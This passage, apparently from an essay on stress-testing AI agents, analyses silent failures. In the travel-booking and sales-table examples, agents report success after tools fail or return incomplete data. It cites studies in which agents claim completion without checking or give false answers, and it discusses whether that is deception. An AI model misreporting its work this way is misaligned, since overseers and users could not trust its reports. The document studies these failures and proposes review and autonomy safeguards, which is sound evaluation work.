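where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent does best by stating its true chance. If that chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.43.

On recorded shopping runs, discrimination was 0.56 after training without a reward for confidence and between 0.82 and 0.88 after training with one. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the first model gave a readable confidence only 56% of the time and the missing values were set to 0.5. A test on live household chores had a better control, a model rewarded for stating its confidence in the right format. The control's discrimination in the first three steps rose by 0.02, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 for models rewarded for accurate confidence. Rewarding accurate confidence did not reduce task success.

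The trained agent learned mainly to recognize tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. That is a serious limitation for stress testing, because a stressor makes the attempt go wrong without changing the task. Hathidara did not inject any faults, so it is unclear whether the agent's confidence would fall if a tool failed during a familiar booking.

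### What follows from a silent drop

Suppose a suite produces the 200-booking table. The case against leaving the agent unattended has four premises:

1. The stressor occurs in use.
2. The stressed tasks were still achievable, and the answer key was right.
3. The drop and the rise in silent failures are too large to be chance.
4. The people responsible for the agent rely on warnings to know when to step in.

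The first three premises are enough to show that the clean score of 90% doesn't justify unattended use where the stressor occurs. The fourth shows that warnings can't be the safeguard there, because they would miss 60 of the 80 failures. The travel office needs another safeguard, such as checking every booking or limiting the agent to holds that expire without charge.

A tester can check the third premise from the table. Silent failures rise from 2.5% of runs to 30%, an increase of 27.5 points with a standard error of about 3.4. With 20 tasks instead of 200, the standard error would be about 11. The warning rate is harder to estimate because only failed runs count towards it. The 75% warning rate in clean runs is based on 20 failures and has a standard error of nearly 10 points. A very good agent may fail too rarely in clean runs for a tester to estimate its warning rate there reliably.

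A large drop without a warning isn't enough to show that the agent was deceiving anyone. A tester would also need evidence that the agent had recognized the failure and reported success anyway. The agent that added up half a sales table probably hadn't detected that rows were missing. The paper calls such answers "fabrication", but the agent invented nothing. In a case that looks worse, Advani found the highest rate of false success, 79% of failures, in a Qwen3 reasoning model whose written reasoning justified the claim of completion without checking it. Even this could be carelessness, and the success rate can't distinguish carelessness from deception.

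Nor does a silent drop show that the agent has bad goals. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer. The rate of false answers and false excuses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. A hidden aim to mislead users would be unlikely to disappear so easily. More probably, the original prompt told the model to answer from the tool's result and never mentioned what to do without one. None of the nine agent frameworks the researchers examined covered that case either. (Every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have looked perfect. The false-alarm rate is unknown.)

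A large drop doesn't show that an agent is generally incapable, either. DeepSeek-V4 recovered from 9.7% of permission errors when Kaynar and colleagues blocked agents from changing file permissions, and from 81.9% when they lifted the block. Its low score reflected what it was allowed to do. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from only 4.2% even with the block lifted, so a lack of ability better explains its result.

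### Objections

One objection is that the stressor is unrealistic. If so, the first premise is false and the argument fails for that stressor. Sethi and colleagues, for example, used simulated tools that never worked, and they don't claim that their failure rates match those of real services. A developer can check how often timeouts occur in the service's error logs, but a reply missing half its rows looks like a success and leaves no error there. To find out how often that happens, the developer has to compare a sample of replies with the original data.

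A finished product may retry failed calls, as the harness in the Princeton study did. Retries remove many announced errors, so a developer should test the agent with the harness that users will get. They don't help when a tool reports success but returns bad data, because no error triggers a retry. For those cases, the harness could check each result for empty, redacted or malformed values and turn them into errors. Sethi and colleagues expect this to reduce false answers, since their model handled reported errors well. Such checks wouldn't catch a well-formed reply with missing rows.

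The condition may also be real but rare. In the example, there are 25 silent failures per 1,000 clean runs and 300 per 1,000 stressed ones. If the stressor affects 1% of runs, the overall rate is about 28 per 1,000, barely above the clean rate. At 10%, it is about 53. Stressed runs account for half of all silent failures once they make up 7.7% of runs. The objection may therefore be right for occasional, scattered faults. But a broken fare service affects every booking until someone repairs it. An office that makes 200 bookings on such a day would have about 60 silent failures that day, even if its yearly average stayed low.

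The last objection is that a person reviews the agent's work. A reviewer who checks every booking against the airline's records doesn't depend on warnings, so in that case the fourth premise is false. But a reviewer who looks only at runs with warnings misses 60 of the 80 failures. Reading the agent's final message won't help much, because a false report of success looks like a true one.

Random checks improve the review with little extra work. If the reviewer also checks one in ten of the runs without a warning, about 17 bookings, they will find on average 0.5 silent failures under clean conditions and 6 under stress. This catches only a tenth of the silent failures, but a reviewer who found six bad bookings in 17 would know that conditions had changed and that the rest needed checking.

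### Stricter requirements for more autonomy

How much a silent failure matters depends on what the agent can do without approval. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. They point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when no one reviews its work.

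In the flight example, the requirement tightens quickly as mistakes become more expensive. Suppose the agent saves $10 of staff time per booking. An undetected mistake costs $2 if the agent only suggests a flight, $20 if it places a hold, and $300 if it buys the ticket. The table multiplies each cost by the silent failure rates of 2.5% and 30%.

| What the agent does alone | Expected loss per booking, clean | Expected loss per booking, stressed |
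|---|---|---|
| Suggests a flight | $0.05 | $0.60 |
| Places a hold | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| Buys the ticket | $7.50 | $90.00 |

The agent's suggestions and holds are worthwhile in both clean and stressed conditions. Letting it buy tickets is worthwhile only in clean conditions, and even then most of the saving is lost. For purchases to break even under stress, the agent's silent failure rate would have to fall from 30% to about 3%. It could get there by failing less often or warning more reliably, though each warning takes up some of the staff time the agent was meant to save.
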